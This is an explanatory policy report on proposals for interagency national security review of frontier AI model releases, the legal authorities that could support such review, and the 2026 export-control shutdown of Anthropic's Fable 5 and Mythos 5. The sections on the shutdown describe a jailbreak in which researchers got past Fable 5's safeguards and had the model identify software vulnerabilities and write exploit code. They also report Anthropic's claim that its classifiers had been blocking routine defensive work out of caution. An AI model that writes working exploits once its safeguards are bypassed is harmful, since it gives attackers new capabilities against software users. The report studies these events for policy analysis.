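# Proposals for interagency national security review of frontier AI model releases and AI partnerships

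## What is a CFIUS-style review, and what would it review in AI?

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) is a group of federal agencies that examines foreign purchases of American businesses, along with some smaller investments and land deals, for risks to national security. The Treasury Department chairs it. The committee can clear a deal, attach conditions to it, or advise the President to forbid it. Some lawmakers, think tanks and advocacy groups now want the government to examine powerful artificial intelligence in a similar way. In a CFIUS-style review, several agencies would examine each case by a deadline and then clear it, clear it with conditions, or block it.

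Support for a CFIUS-style review of AI grew in 2026. In May, according to CNA's *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts*, the White House was weighing how to respond to Mythos, an Anthropic model that could make complex cyberattacks faster and easier. No statute specified what officials could demand to see before such a model was released, and CFIUS was a familiar pattern for writing one.

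The Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2026) traces CFIUS from a series of executive orders to a 1988 law, which Congress passed while Japanese firms were buying American defence suppliers. Congress wrote the committee itself into law in 2007, after a company from the United Arab Emirates tried to buy commercial operations at six American ports. In 2018 it extended the committee's reviews to minority stakes in sensitive businesses and to some real estate near military sites. Each expansion responded to a new kind of deal. Reviewing AI model releases would be a larger step, because a release is not a deal.

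### Who sits on the committee, and how a case starts

CFIUS has nine voting members: the heads of the Treasury, Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, Justice and State departments, the head of the White House science office, and the U.S. Trade Representative. The Secretary of Labor and the Director of National Intelligence are non-voting members. In the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, Congress listed only seven of the voting members and let the President add others, permanently or for a single case, so the Secretary of Agriculture joins when a deal concerns farming. For each case, the Treasury picks one or more lead agencies to negotiate any conditions and later check that the companies comply.

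Most CFIUS reviews start when the companies request one. Filing is voluntary for most deals, but it is mandatory when a foreign government acquires a substantial interest in certain sensitive businesses, and for certain deals that involve critical technologies. CFIUS can also open a case on its own initiative, even years after an unfiled deal closes, and the President can order the buyer to sell. A cleared deal gets "safe harbor", meaning the government will not review it again except in narrow circumstances, such as false statements in the filing. Companies can file either a full notice or a short declaration. A declaration is normally no more than five pages, and the committee must respond to it within 30 days.

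### One deal, from filing to decision

Suppose a foreign telecommunications company with no government owners agrees to buy 60 percent of a small American AI developer. The two companies file a full notice on Monday 1 March 2027. Because they concede in the notice that CFIUS has jurisdiction, the committee must accept it or comment on it within ten business days, by 15 March. Treasury staff find the notice complete on Wednesday 10 March and send it to the member agencies. Under CFIUS's published timetable, the review starts on the next business day, Thursday 11 March, and lasts up to 45 days. The 45th day is a Saturday, so the agencies have until Monday 26 April.

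The Director of National Intelligence must give the committee a threat analysis within 30 days of acceptance, by 9 April. The agencies combine it with their own assessment of what the buyer might want to do and could do, where the American business is exposed, and how much harm would follow. The companies have three business days to answer the agencies' questions unless Treasury grants them more time.

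In this case the agencies fear that the buyer's engineers could copy the developer's unreleased models. They have found no remedy by Thursday 22 April, so they close the review a little early and open an investigation the same day. The investigation may take another 45 days, which again end on a weekend, so the committee has until Monday 7 June. One 15-day extension is possible. Under the U.S. Treasury Department's *Completion or termination of investigation and report to the President*, the head of the lead agency must request it in writing, on the grounds of either an event beyond anyone's control or the protection of national security.

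If the investigation resolves the agencies' concern, CFIUS tells the companies in writing that it has concluded all action, and the purchase goes ahead with safe harbor. If a concern remains but conditions could address it, the lead agency negotiates a mitigation agreement, which contains binding conditions that the parties accept in return for clearance. Here the agreement might require that the developer's unreleased models stay on servers the buyer's staff cannot reach, and that an outside auditor be allowed to inspect the access logs. CFIUS may accept such terms only if it concludes that they resolve the security concern, after considering whether they are likely to work and whether the government can verify and enforce them. A company that breaks the terms risks penalties and, for a serious breach, a new review.

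If the agencies see no workable terms, or the companies refuse them, the case can go to the President, who must announce a decision within 15 days, here by Tuesday 22 June. CFIUS can suspend a purchase while studying it but cannot block it by itself. The committee also refers a case to the President when its members cannot agree, and the Treasury Secretary then reports the competing views. To block the deal, the President must find credible evidence that the foreign buyer might threaten national security, and must judge that other laws, apart from emergency economic powers, do not give him enough authority to deal with the threat. Courts cannot review the President's action or those findings.

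The periods from the first day of review to the President's decision add up to 105 days, or 120 with the extension. Cases can take longer because companies may withdraw a notice with the committee's consent and refile it, which restarts the count, and because every deadline pauses during a lapse in government funding. Companies withdrew 58 notices during investigations in 2025 and refiled most of them, according to the Congressional Research Service.

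CFIUS reviews rarely end in a blocked deal. Of the 207 notices in 2025, 114 went to an investigation and 25 ended with mitigation measures. In seven cases the parties abandoned the deal because CFIUS could not resolve its concerns or because they would not accept its terms. Presidents have prohibited only 11 transactions since 1990, and the government never enforced two of those orders. At the end of 2025, CFIUS was monitoring 234 mitigation agreements and conditions. An AI review modeled on CFIUS would be mainly a bargaining process, and it would leave the agencies with years of monitoring.

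### Export licences, the other template

The government also runs an interagency security review of exports. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides whether American companies may send controlled goods, software and technology abroad. Its authority extends to "deemed exports," in which a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States. The law treats such a release as an export to that person's country.

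Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, the bureau must act on an application or refer it to other agencies within 9 days of registering it. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State then have 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial. An agency that recommends denial must cite a legal basis for it. An agency that sends no reasoned recommendation in time is treated as having no objection, so its silence doesn't delay the application.

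When agencies disagree about an export license application, the chair of an interagency Operating Committee decides within 14 days. A dissenting agency has 5 days to appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, which votes within 11 days. An agency then has 5 days to appeal to a review board under the Secretary of Commerce, which has 11 days to decide, and a dissenting agency head has 5 more days to appeal to the President. Together with the earlier review of the application, these steps add up to 90 days, the limit for resolving an application or sending it to the President. An application can take longer because the count stops while the applicant answers questions, while officials check a foreign recipient, and while other governments give assurances about how the goods will be used. The 14-day limit is also flexible, since the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Operating Committee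 (OC)* describes the chair as deciding in 14 days "on average".

Export licensing differs from CFIUS review in three ways that matter for AI. CFIUS studies a buyer and what a stake in an American company would give them, while licensing officials study an item, its destination and its user. An exporter who needs a licence must get it before shipping, but most investors may close a deal without filing and risk a later review. The Commerce Department decides most licence applications alone or after consulting other agencies, whereas CFIUS members try to reach a common position.

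A CFIUS clearance and an export licence differ most in what happens after approval. The clearance is close to final, while the licence covers only the items, uses and parties in the application, and the bureau may revoke it without notice. A developer planning a product launch would much prefer the CFIUS rule, but an official who expects to discover new dangers in a model after its release has good reason to prefer the licensing rule.

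### What the AI proposals borrow

Proposals for AI repeatedly draw on four features of CFIUS, though few include all of them: joint review by several agencies, fixed deadlines, negotiated conditions, and presidential authority over the final decision.

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, adopted the first two in a loose form. According to De Mooy (2026), *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, the order told a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework under which developers give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before release. Participation is nominally voluntary. De Mooy accepts that review before release is reasonable in principle, but she objects that a 30-day window does little for developers if the government publishes neither the threshold that triggers a review nor its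 possible outcomes. CFIUS also keeps its case files secret, but its definitions, deadlines and possible outcomes are set out in published law, so a company can work out whether a review applies to it and how that review could end.

Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, proposes a review with deadlines and conditions like those of CFIUS but no decision by the President. He wants Congress to create an independent agency that would review models within 30 days and fit the remedy to the problem. A narrow "jailbreak" (a trick that gets a model past its safeguards) would call for a patch and monitoring, while a moderate increase in what misusers could do would call for conditional deployment. Courts could review the agency's orders, and an order would lapse if the agency missed its deadline, so the government would bear the consequences of delay.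 Rasser prefers an agency whose leaders serve fixed terms because he fears that political grudges could decide cases, and reserving the decision for the President would not remove that fear. Defenders of a presidential decision can reply that an elected official should answer for a choice with such large security and commercial stakes.

### Models, weights and access

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. The definition changes as the technology does, so lawmakers need a proxy that a company can check in advance. Americans for Responsible Innovation, the advocacy group whose letter to officials CNA reported, would cover companies that spend at least $100 million a year on computing power to train frontier models or earn at least $500 million a year from AI. Those thresholds are easy to verify, but they measure a company's spending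 or revenue, not what a particular model can do. A capability test would measure the danger more directly but is much harder to write into law. De Mooy suggests pairing secret government tests with a public threshold, as export rules have long done with encryption key length.

A model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers adjusted during training until the model performs well. Training a frontier model takes enormous computing power, but copying the finished weights takes only storage and a network connection. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines, alter it, and often remove its safeguards with modest further training.

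Developers offer models to the public in two main ways. With hosted access, users send queries to the developer's servers, where the weights stay, so the developer can watch for misuse, change the safeguards or switch the model off. With an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. Researchers and small companies benefit greatly because they can study and adapt the model without permission, but the developer cannot recall the copies.

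A mitigation agreement can therefore do much more with a hosted model than with an open-weight one. In June 2026, when the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign person could use two Anthropic models, the company shut both down worldwide. Nobody could have shut down a model already on thousands of private computers, so the government has almost all its leverage over an open-weight release before publication.

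### The three objects of review

Most of the proposals concern model releases. *Check Before Launch*, from the think tank Third Way, calls for a mandatory review before any frontier model reaches the American public, built around the question "Is this model safe to release?" The proposal would also continue oversight after that determination, whereas CFIUS typically makes a single decision about a single transaction. A release also has no foreign buyer for the agencies to study. The risk comes from what the model can do in anyone's hands, so officials would have to test the model to assess it. CFIUS's powers depend on a foreign person acquiring an interest in something American, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* accordingly lists CFIUS review among the "somewhat less promising" existing government tools.

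Foreign compute deals give a foreign company or state large-scale access to advanced AI chips or data centres. The chips may go abroad, or the customer may rent computing power over a network from machines in the United States. A customer could use that power to train a model for an unfriendly military, or pass the hardware on to a country that cannot buy it directly. Licensing officials already ask who will use goods sent abroad and whether they might be diverted. CFIUS adds experience with conditions that stay in force for years, which a deal for a data centre would need.

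The remaining category is investments and partnerships, including foreign stakes in AI labs, joint ventures, research collaborations, and arrangements to share a model with an outside party. CFIUS already examines foreign takeovers, and it can examine a minority stake in a company that develops critical technologies if the foreign investor gains a board seat or access to private technical information. It usually cannot review a research collaboration that involves no transfer of shares, even if the foreign partner learns as much as an investor would.

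Model sharing also shows how the categories can overlap. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, Conner (2026) noted that, as of October 2026, the administration had still not published its framework for reviewing releases, and outsiders could not tell whether the framework barred developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, officials are already using a release review to control partnerships.

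## What can the US government already block under existing law?

Existing law gives the federal government wide power over dealings between American AI companies and foreigners, but little power over what an American company sells to Americans. In a 2024 memorandum, the Institute for Law & AI ranked eleven groups of legal authorities by how much they could help officials track and license powerful models. The Defense Production Act came first, followed by export controls and emergency powers, and CFIUS review came sixth. The Institute's short answer to whether these powers could add up to a complete licensing regime was "no". Since then, the government has used export controls to restrict access to a model for the first time, and the Supreme Court has narrowly interpreted the President's emergency economic powers.

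### Why CFIUS cannot reach a model release

CFIUS can review only a "covered transaction", in which a foreign person acquires an interest in an American business or property. When an American lab releases its own model, no foreign person acquires any part of the lab, so there is no transaction for CFIUS to review or the President to block, however dangerous the model is. A customer in Berlin who buys a subscription gets a service, not shares, a board seat or a say in the company's decisions. A foreign government that downloaded the weights would likewise have a copy of the model but no interest in the lab.

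Enforcement of CFIUS decisions also depends on ownership. In February 2026, according to Faegre Drinker (2026), the United States went to federal court for the first time to enforce a presidential CFIUS order, which prohibited a Chinese company from acquiring a California video communications business. A court can enforce such an order by making the buyer give up the company, but this remedy doesn't apply to a model release because there is no buyer.

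The Institute for Law & AI did see a supporting role for CFIUS. Congress gave CFIUS authority over minority stakes partly because a Pentagon report had warned that Chinese investors were using them to avoid review of their investments in American startups, including AI companies. By screening such stakes, CFIUS can help keep American advances from moving to countries where US law has no force. But when officials wanted to stop a model in June 2026, they turned to export law.

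### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act during the Korean War to let the President direct domestic industry for the "national defense", and has since expanded that phrase to cover many kinds of emergency. The Institute for Law & AI ranked the Act first partly because the Biden administration was already using it. Section 705 lets the President demand information from companies, and the Commerce Department used it under Executive Order 14110 to require developers of the most powerful models to report on their training, the security of their weights, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

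Section 705 lets the government require a company to answer questions, but not to delay a product. To force a delay, officials would need the Act's power to "allocate" materials, services and facilities. The Institute described two ways to use that power. The government could reserve scarce chips for companies that meet its safety requirements, or it could order a company that doesn't meet them to put other work ahead of a dangerous model. Either would be a more aggressive use of the Act than any before. No administration has used the allocation power since the Cold War, and during the COVID-19 pandemic agencies used the Act mainly to speed up production of masks, ventilators and other supplies.

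Opponents of the Biden order argued that the Defense Production Act concerns production and cannot support restrictions. The Institute considered that argument legally dubious because the Act's text is broad. But past practice gives the opponents some support. No President had ever used the Act to keep a finished commercial product off the market, and a judge would probably notice that. The Act also needs periodic renewal. Congress's 2019 renewal ran only to September 2025, so a new order would depend on later extensions.

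### Export controls

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department its main authority over exports of products with both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of more than 3,000 items that need a licence for some or all destinations. BIS can also restrict an export because of who will use it or for what purpose. To act at once, it can send a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a particular activity now needs a licence. The letter takes effect without the public comment period that a new regulation normally requires. In August 2022, BIS sent Nvidia a letter restricting sales of certain chips to China and Russia.

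In 2024 the Institute for Law & AI thought BIS could in theory use these tools on AI models. The Biden administration then wrote a rule that would have added model weights to the control list, but BIS rescinded it in May 2025. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent an "is informed" letter imposing a licence requirement, which led Anthropic to shut down its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes this as the first use of export controls on access to an AI model. The department lifted the restriction on 30 June.

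As Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains, the department cited two provisions in its letter to Anthropic. The first is a regulation on exports that support military intelligence in a limited set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but the letter covered foreign nationals of every country and did not identify any military-intelligence use. The second is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. This section fits a new AI model better, but it helps the government only if letting someone use a model counts as exporting it.

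Commerce has fairly regularly sent "is informed" letters to restrict semiconductor sales to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). The Anthropic letter was new in scope because it applied to all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States.

### Is a foreign user's query an export?

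Rozenshtein separates three things the government might try to control: a model's weights, the dangerous answers it can produce, and any use of the model at all.

The argument for controlling weights is the strongest because the weights are the technology itself. Sending them abroad would be an export in the ordinary sense, and showing them to a foreign engineer in California could be a deemed export. But the weights of a hosted model stay on the developer's servers, so controlling them would affect the company's foreign employees, not its foreign customers. Rozenshtein warns that such a control could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

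Dangerous answers are harder to classify. Under the export regulations, "technology" includes information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. If a model explains how to build controlled software for cyberattacks, the explanation might qualify, and the user has clearly received it. But Commerce did not limit its letter to such answers. Mayer Brown (2026) points out that the department did not identify the controlled items for which the models were supposedly necessary. A ban on all foreign use also stops harmless requests, such as a Canadian lawyer asking for help with a contract. Rozenshtein thinks the government would have to defend so broad a ban as a precaution, on the grounds that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably block the dangerous answers. Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether the safeguards could do so.

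The main dispute is over ordinary access. In defence of the government's reading, Loveless (2026), in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, argues that export law has always covered intangible technology and software. On this view, if officials believe that a jailbreak could give foreigners new cyber capabilities, it is prudent to stop access before settling the technical argument. The government could also point to "distillation", in which someone trains a model on another model's answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic has warned that foreign labs, including the Chinese company DeepSeek, have copied its models' abilities this way. A customer who can do that arguably receives much more than a series of answers.

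The opposing argument depends on what counts as a "release" under the deemed-export rule. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access is not one because it does not reveal the underlying technology. BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. Fable 5's users never see its weights, architecture or source code, so Harvard Law Review calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat an exchange with the model as a release. Mayer Brown likewise finds that the letter departs from the Commerce Department's consistent position on remote access to software.

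Distillation does not fully answer this objection. The deemed-export rule excludes "object code", the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The Harvard Law Review argues that if the possibility of such laborious copying does not make object code a release, the possibility of distillation should not make a chatbot's answers a release. The comparison is imperfect, since distillation can reproduce a model's abilities without recovering its weights. But that is a better reason for Congress to amend the law than for officials to read the current definition more broadly.

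In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would amend existing law to extend export jurisdiction to foreigners who use controlled American technology over a network. Rozenshtein takes the vote as a sign that the House did not think existing law covered such use. A vote by one chamber is weak evidence of what an older statute means, since legislators also pass bills to remove doubt. It carries more weight here because BIS had taken much the same position in its own rules.

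Tech Policy Press argues that export controls are a poor fit for hosted models because Congress and BIS built them around separate transfers of an identifiable item from one party to another, while a hosted model is a service that people use continuously from many places. A licensing officer can ask where a shipment of chips is going and who will receive it. A hosted model involves no shipment, and the same customer may ask it a harmless question and later a dangerous one.

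Still, the better reading of the text might not win in court. Cremean (2025), a law journal article on the export statute, argues that courts will uphold agencies' export decisions. The Export Control Reform Act exempts the department's work under it from the judicial review provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law normally used to challenge federal agencies. A challenger therefore has to argue that officials acted outside the statute altogether or violated the Constitution, which is harder than showing that they explained their decision poorly.

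### Published weights and free speech

Export law gives the government the least power over developers who want to publish a model's weights. The regulations generally do not cover software that is publicly available without restrictions on further sharing, so the Institute for Law & AI thinks BIS generally cannot use them to stop the publication of open-source software. In the 1990s, courts struck down export rules that prevented people from publishing encryption software, holding that they were unconstitutional "prior restraints", or government bans on speech before it takes place.

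The government would have a stronger argument for restricting the publication of weights than it had for encryption code, because programmers read and discuss source code, but nobody can learn an idea by reading billions of numbers. The Institute accepts that this difference could matter, but calls the First Amendment question very uncertain. It also mentions a possible way around the publication exception, through separate export rules that forbid Americans to "support" certain foreign weapons and military-intelligence programmes. Some lawyers argue that giving such a programme access to a model could count as support even if the model is public. That theory would require evidence about a particular user or use, so it is a poor basis for stopping a general release.

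Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic could also have claimed the publication exception for Fable 5 because the model was widely available. The claim seems weaker for a hosted model, since Anthropic gave users access to the software without distributing the software itself.

### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the President regulate or prohibit transactions involving a foreign country or national after declaring a national emergency over a threat that comes at least substantially from abroad. The Institute for Law & AI counted 71 emergencies declared under the National Emergencies Act, and IEEPA was the sole or main basis for 65 of them. The Institute suggested that a President could use IEEPA to make American labs pass a safety evaluation before selling subscriptions overseas.

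Because IEEPA covers transactions, the government would not have to prove that a query "releases" technology, as it would under export law. The Treasury Department's sanctions on Russia already restrict some cloud-based services.

The Berman Amendment greatly weakens IEEPA here because it prevents the President from using the law to restrict "informational materials". A separate exception protects personal communications. Most chatbot output is text, which looks very much like information. The government could argue that working code for a cyberattack is a tool, even though it is text. That argument might justify blocking particular answers, but it would do little to justify blocking every foreign user. The Institute also found it unclear whether the exceptions would cover sending model weights overseas.

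In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, decided on 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the President's power under IEEPA to "regulate" importation does not include the power to impose tariffs, according to Venable's *Supreme Court Invalidates IEEPA Tariffs with Justices Split on Major Questions Doctrine* (2026). The ruling has limited direct effect on AI, because IEEPA expressly allows the President to prohibit transactions. But a licensing system for models based on the statute's general terms would probably face close scrutiny.

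### The Legion LegalTech lawsuit

The only reported lawsuit against the June order came from one of Anthropic's customers. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued the government in federal court in Washington on 23 June 2026. According to CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access*, the order had cut off Legion's software developers in Canada and disrupted its business. Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", because a company that falls behind in such a fast-moving market may never catch up. It asked the court to set the order aside and said it would seek a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped enforcement while the case continued.

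Legion argued that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act and IEEPA and violated the Administrative Procedure Act, and it also relied on the Berman Amendment. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports that the complaint also said no existing export classification covers access to cloud-hosted models, and that all frontier models can find vulnerabilities in software, the ability that alarmed the government. If the second point is right, it undermines the government's reason for singling out one company, but it would not show that the government lacked the power to act.

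The court never ruled on any of this. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on 7 July that the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions a week after Legion sued, and that Legion then dropped its claims. The case lasted about two weeks, well short of the 60 days the government normally has to answer a complaint. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, had defended the order mainly on the facts, saying that the jailbreak was serious and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. His account leaves open whether a query counts as an export.

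Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said afterwards that the case was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Anthropic had the strongest interest in a ruling, but it worked with the government to get the order lifted instead of challenging it in court. A developer that needs the department's goodwill for its next model has good reason to settle, so the legal question could stay open through several more orders.

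### The major questions argument

Legion's most ambitious argument concerned the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to clearly authorize an agency's claim to a power of vast economic or political significance. Rasser considers it the most consequential part of the suit. If courts apply the doctrine to AI, he argues, the government will need clear authorization from Congress for any durable system of restrictions. The doctrine fits the June order in some ways, since Commerce had never used the export statute to control access to an AI model and the order took a major commercial product off the market worldwide.

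The tariff ruling supports this argument less than it might seem to, because the justices who struck down the tariffs disagreed about the major questions doctrine. Crowell & Moring's *Major Questions, Major Drama* describes Justice Kagan's objection that the doctrine has led the Court to "override" the best reading of statutes instead of helping to discover it. The three dissenters, Justices Kavanaugh, Alito and Thomas, had applied the doctrine in earlier cases but would not apply it to IEEPA. Del Terzo (2026), in *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources*, considers the doctrine's future far from settled.

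A future challenger may not need the major questions doctrine to win. The government lost the tariff case even though members of the majority disagreed about the doctrine, and a court could reject the June order because a query is not a "release". Congress could respond to that narrower ruling by changing one definition, while a ruling based on the doctrine could threaten a wider range of attempts to regulate models under old statutes.

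Two other cases show how much may depend on the judges. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company sought limits on military use of its models. In August a federal judge in Northern California found that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). In September a divided appeals court panel in Washington ruled that the Pentagon was justified in citing national security to exclude the models (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*). Both cases concern what the military buys, so neither decides whether the government can stop a public release.

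### Four cases

| Case | Closest existing authority | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| An American lab offers a closed model to users in the US | Defense Production Act: demands for information, and perhaps the allocation power | The power to demand information cannot stop a release, and no President has used allocation this way |
| A lab posts a model's weights for anyone to download | Export controls, if officials act before publication | The regulations generally exempt published software, and a ban could violate the First Amendment |
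| A foreign fund buys a stake in an American lab | CFIUS | A small passive stake, with no control, board seat or access to technical information, may fall outside its jurisdiction |
| A foreign user queries a model hosted in the US | Export controls through an "is informed" letter, or IEEPA | A query may not be a "release" of technology, and the Berman Amendment limits IEEPA |

The government has the least power over domestic releases, even though many people have these in mind when they call for a review of AI models. The June order did cut off American users, but only because Anthropic could not reliably tell which of its customers were foreign nationals. Anthropic has since updated its privacy policy to say that it may collect information about citizenship and nationality, according to Mondaq (2026). If the company becomes able to identify foreign nationals, a similar order could cut them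 off while every American kept access, including any who wanted to misuse the model.

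## How did the government review model releases in 2026 without a statute?

In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on AI that disclaimed any licensing of models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic. Anthropic's models were shut down that month, and a new OpenAI model had a restricted launch. Officials finished review rules by August but were still keeping them from the public in mid-October.

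### Executive Order 14409

Most of Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), concerns cyber defence. Trump gave agencies 30 days to start strengthening federal networks and to set up a clearinghouse through which officials and companies would find software vulnerabilities and distribute patches. Because a model that is good at finding flaws helps defenders as well as attackers, he also told officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools, including the most capable models where appropriate.

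Under Section 3 of the order, three departments lead the review of new models: the Treasury; the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department), acting through the National Security Agency (NSA); and Homeland Security, acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. They consult the White House chief of staff, the President's science adviser and the Commerce Department. Section 3 names no role for the State, Justice and Energy departments, which all vote in CFIUS, but the lead departments may bring in other agencies.

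Trump gave these officials 60 days, until 1 August, to build a classified process for testing the cyber capabilities of AI models and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Unlike in CFIUS, one official, the NSA Director, makes that determination, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the head of CISA and others. The threshold measures only cyber capability, so it would not cover a model whose only unusual danger was that it could help someone make a biological weapon.

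Within the same 60 days, the agencies had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered, and can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. That period was 90 days in the unsigned draft described in Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*. The developer and the government can also jointly choose "trusted partners" who get the model early to protect critical infrastructure.

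The 30 days in the order come before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners". Press reports usually describe them as the period before public release, which may be much later. For example, a developer that plans to give a covered model to 20 banks and security firms on 1 October and to the public on 1 November could open it to the government on 1 September, two months before the public launch.

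The 30-day limit applies only to the government's access. Trump's order sets no deadline for officials to reach a conclusion and does not list the possible conclusions. It makes access subject to "appropriate" protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property, and against insider leaks, but leaves the terms to the framework.

Section 3 of the order ends with a disclaimer that nothing in the section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. The disclaimer limits only Section 3, and a later provision preserves every power that agencies already have by law, so the Commerce Department could use export law against a model without contradicting the order's text. Another provision prevents anyone from enforcing the order in court, so a developer could not sue on the basis of the disclaimer.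 On 8 June, Heath's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) criticized the order for resting on broad executive discretion and seeking to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability. The Commerce Department sent its letter four days later.

### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5, the version for general use, had strong safeguards, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block requests that look dangerous. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government then learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code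 showing how to exploit one of them.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, reached the company at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. According to the text reproduced by News Times (2026), Anthropic needed a licence to export either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The term "foreign person" excludes lawful permanent residents, but it covered Anthropic employees who were neither citizens nor permanent residents.

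Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone that evening. Its other models stayed available.

The department did not publish the letter, which is normal for an "is informed" notice, but Bloomberg published it four days later. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that nothing about the episode appeared in the Federal Register. It also reports that at a G7 summit lunch that month with Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, President Macron of France warned that America could "turn off the switch" from one day to the next. He said this would hurt both the economies that build on American AI and the AI companies.

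### Two accounts of the shutdown

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, called the order a misunderstanding. The company wrote that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which was essentially asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. The vulnerabilities in the demonstration Anthropic reviewed were minor and already known, and it found that other public models could discover them without a jailbreak. Before the launch, Anthropic had worked with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers to attack Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours. None had found a "universal" jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities.

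Anthropic argued that no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak, and that applying the government's standard to the whole industry would essentially stop new releases.

Anthropic's later tests gave its case some support. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5, and every model Anthropic tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same point about other models in an open letter, according to the Atlantic Council. But Anthropic had the most to gain from its tests, and they cover only the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. The fact that weaker models can find an easy flaw is little evidence of how Fable 5 would handle a hard one once someone had got past its safeguards. Anthropic responds that the technique unlocked only routine defensive work, which its classifiers had been blocking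 out of caution.

Officials gave different reasons for the controls. In his letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The administration also claimed that Anthropic had not responded seriously after Amazon raised the jailbreak, Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported. An unnamed senior official told Politico that the controls were a last resort after officials had spent hours "begging" the company to cooperate, according to the Atlantic Council.

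The official's complaint and Anthropic's complaint could both be accurate. Officials may have described the problem urgently for hours without handing over anything that engineers could test. The government's two reasons are harder to connect. A jailbreak works for an American as well as for a foreigner, so fear of jailbreaks does not by itself justify a rule based on nationality. Fear of foreign intelligence services does support such a rule, but it justifies covering users in Canada or Japan only if officials expected those services to use accounts in friendly countries.

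A congressional letter of 18 June, published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), asked the Commerce Department for the factual basis of the claimed military intelligence risk and whether it had followed the interagency and public notice process that the export statute requires for controls on emerging technology. Just Security reported speculation that the government was targeting Anthropic over its earlier dispute with the Pentagon. Just Security suggested that the department could end this speculation by publishing the nature of the threat, the steps that would remove it, and the likelihood that other companies' models had the same weakness.

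### The terms of the return

Two weeks of talks followed. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that they had "yielded significant progress" and lifted the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for organizations listed in an annex, including their foreign employees. DW described these first users as a small group of American cybersecurity firms. Anthropic's foreign employees could also use Mythos 5 again. By August the government had approved roughly 100 organizations, according to De Mooy, and had published no criteria for getting on the list. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time".

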